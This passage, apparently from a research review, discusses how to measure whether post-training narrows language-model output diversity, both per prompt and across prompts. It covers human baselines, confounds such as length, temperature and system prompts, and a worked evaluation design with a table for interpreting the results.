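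The table also shows how much each measure depends on the prompt. Giving two different models the same prompt cuts the embedding distance from 0.895 to 0.176, but cuts the opening-template distance only from 0.357 to 0.324. When both the prompt and the model are the same, the opening-template distance drops to 0.068. So how a response opens seems to depend much more on the model than on the prompt.

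We would expect this if each model reused its openings across prompts, but it could also happen if each model had a separate habit for each prompt. The same ambiguity affects the opening scores of Roongta and colleagues. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the distance between the same model's responses to different prompts, which the table does not include.

Qiu and colleagues also followed two post-training pipelines. They found that conventions specific to each model emerged during SFT, and that preference optimisation then strengthened some differences and weakened others. This is another reason to keep the scores separate, since a single average could hide changes in opposite directions.

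### Human answers to the same prompts

Several human answers to each prompt are the natural baseline for testing whether models write less variedly than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers for three prompts, but did not use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Older answers, or answers from people researchers can observe, would be safer.

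Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used Reddit and StackExchange questions that several people had answered. They sampled responses to the same questions from two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared their length and variation with those of the human answers. The models' answers were longer and varied less within a question. Telling a model to write like an ordinary forum user shortened its answers and raised some measures of variation, but substantial differences remained.

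SFT on the human answers, weighted equally, moved both length and variation towards the human values, even on questions from the other site. This suggests that these models can still produce varied answers and that SFT does not inevitably narrow their output. Karouzos and colleagues similarly found that Olmo 3's output became more diverse when it learned from more varied examples.

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained models on one set of human answers, either weighting them equally or favouring popular ones. In all four combinations of model and site, favouring popular answers lowered the probability the model gave to unseen human answers. Favouring unpopular answers also lowered it, as did assigning the same unequal weights at random. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty predicts this. If the reference model already matches the distribution of human answers, any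 reward that differs between those answers moves the model away from that distribution.

Human variety is not always the right target, though. Forum answers include mistakes and jokes. They also come from different people, so sixteen samples from one model are compared with answers from sixteen people, while one person asked the same question sixteen times might give much the same answer each time. Variation between people is the relevant standard for a tool meant to represent a range of opinions, but it may be far too high for an assistant that gives medical advice.

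The difference also matters across prompts. If a different person answers each prompt, the pool contains many personal styles, and any single writer will look repetitive by comparison. A fairer test of whether a model overuses templates would also include sets of texts by one author on many subjects.

### Confounds

Cross-prompt scores depend strongly on the subjects of the prompts. Suppose two responses have a similarity of 0.7 if their prompts share a subject and 0.1 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.4 if the prompts are split evenly between two subjects, but 0.13 if they are split evenly among twenty. The same model would have a cross-prompt distance (one minus the average similarity) of 0.60 on the first set of prompts and 0.87 on the second. Cross-prompt scores are therefore comparable only when they are computed on the same prompts.

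Set size affects the number of groups a clustering algorithm finds, as well as EAD and the Vendi score. Schaeffer and colleagues had 750 metaphors about time from their own models and 2,150 from the original ones, so they also tested smaller samples of equal size. Matching the number of responses from each model matters too, since one unusual model can change the result for a whole pool.

Longer responses can appear more varied. Across the 15 newer models, 132 of the 750 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. The effective number of different comparisons was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted, but 1.9 among the 617 responses that gave only one. Most of the apparent variety came from five models that wrote lists. Anyone who compares checkpoints should check whether training made responses longer or replaced single answers with lists of options, and should recompute the scores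 on responses of similar length. Yuan and colleagues tested whether people prefer the more human-like of two answers and found a weak association, which disappeared or reversed when they compared only answers within ten words of each other in length.

Using the same temperature for two checkpoints doesn't make their sampling equally random, because training may have sharpened the token probabilities. The comparison is still valid for users who see both models at that setting. To find out whether training did more than sharpen the probabilities, researchers can sample each checkpoint at several temperatures and compare diversity where quality is equal. This is harder with commercial models because not every provider lets users set the same options.

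The instructions around a request can also have a large effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors in five ways, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This instruction raised the effective number of directions of variation in the pooled embeddings from 43.7 to 120.2, even though it produced the shortest responses. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. They did not test whether quality fell. Two checkpoints with different default system prompts could therefore differ sharply on one diversity score even if they were trained identically.

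The chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, raises a similar problem when a study starts from a base model, as Li, Zhu and colleagues did when they compared story continuations. Running both models in both formats would separate the effects of format and training. Fortier and colleagues found that a friendly opening line made base models more uniform, which suggests that the effect of format can be large.

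Finally, post-training removes errors, which also lowers diversity. When a task has an answer key, researchers can separate out this effect, as Karouzos and colleagues did. For open-ended tasks, they can discard incoherent or irrelevant responses. They should then keep only prompts for which every checkpoint has enough valid responses. Otherwise, a weak base model's scores would come mainly from easy prompts, while the assistant's would come from all of them.

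### A worked design

A team that wants to know how one stage of training on AI feedback changed a model could use the following design to measure both per-prompt and cross-prompt diversity.

1. Choose 480 prompts, 30 for each of 16 kinds of task, such as recipes, letters, explanations and stories. Leave out instructions about style, and write paraphrases for a subset.
2. Sample 16 responses to every prompt from the checkpoint just before the training stage and from the one just after it. Use the same system prompt, chat template, length limit and temperature, then repeat at a second temperature.
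3. Collect at least five human answers to each of 100 or more of the prompts, and record who wrote them.
4. Mark incorrect, incoherent and irrelevant responses, and calculate every score with and without them.
5. For per-prompt diversity, score the 16 responses to each prompt and average over prompts.
6. For cross-prompt diversity, draw one prompt from each kind of task, take one response to each, and score these 16 responses together. Repeat this 1,000 times and average. Do the same with 16 prompts from a single kind of task.
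7. Score content and form separately. Content scores could include sentence-level matching and labelled ideas, and form scores the opening match rate, use of lists and headings, and grammatical templates.

The sets in steps 5 and 6 are the same size, so differences between them cannot be due to set size. When the team compares models with people, it should use five model responses per prompt for any score that depends on set size.

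To estimate uncertainty, the team should resample prompts and keep all responses to a prompt together. Sixteen responses to one prompt carry less information than sixteen responses to sixteen prompts. For a simple average, such as the share of responses that use a list, the effective number of independent responses is

NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of prompts, K is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With 480 prompts, 16 samples and a correlation of 0.5, the 7,680 responses are worth only about 900 independent ones. Treating them as 7,680 would make the error bars about a third of their proper width.

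Each resample should draw the same prompts for both checkpoints, because the goal is to measure the change between them. A resample will include some prompts more than once, so when scoring prompts within one kind of task, the software must not pair two copies of the same prompt. Otherwise, it would count repeated samples as responses to different prompts. Resampling prompts does not measure chance differences between training runs, and the team would have to repeat the training to estimate those.

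The table shows how to read the change in any one score. "Unchanged" means the error bars rule out a change large enough to matter. For embedding distance, the team should first estimate how far the cross-prompt score would drop if the samples for each prompt simply became more alike, as in the calculation for the OPT models. Only a larger drop should count as a fall.

| Per-prompt diversity | Cross-prompt diversity | Reading | What to check next |
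|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Answers to each prompt became more alike, while different prompts still get different answers | Whether the lost variety consisted of errors |
| Falls | Falls | Answers became more alike both for one prompt and across prompts | Which opening, layout or idea spread |
| Unchanged | Falls | Different prompts now get more similar answers, although repeated samples vary as much as before | Whether the pattern appears in every kind of task |
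| Unchanged | Unchanged | Training did not narrow this feature | Other features, especially form |
| Rises | Falls | The model varies more on each prompt but draws on a smaller range that many prompts share | The most common openings and phrases |
| Rises | Unchanged | Prompts share more of the same range of answers | Whether answers became less specific to the prompt |
| Falls | Rises | Each prompt gets a more fixed answer, and these answers differ more from one another | Whether the earlier model often went off topic |
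| Unchanged | Rises | Answers depend more on the prompt | Length and copied prompt wording |
| Rises | Rises | Answers became more varied overall | Whether quality fell |

Content and form can change in different ways. Suppose that after post-training, answers to the same prompt vary less in content, content across prompts varies as much as before, and openings match more often across all kinds of task. The model has then settled on one answer per prompt and also begun to use a shared opening across prompts. Comparison with human answers shows how much either change matters. If people vary as little as the trained model on a question, the narrowing may have brought the model closer to them. If one author's texts on many subjects share openings as often as the model's do, the model's openings are no more repetitive than an ordinary writer's.
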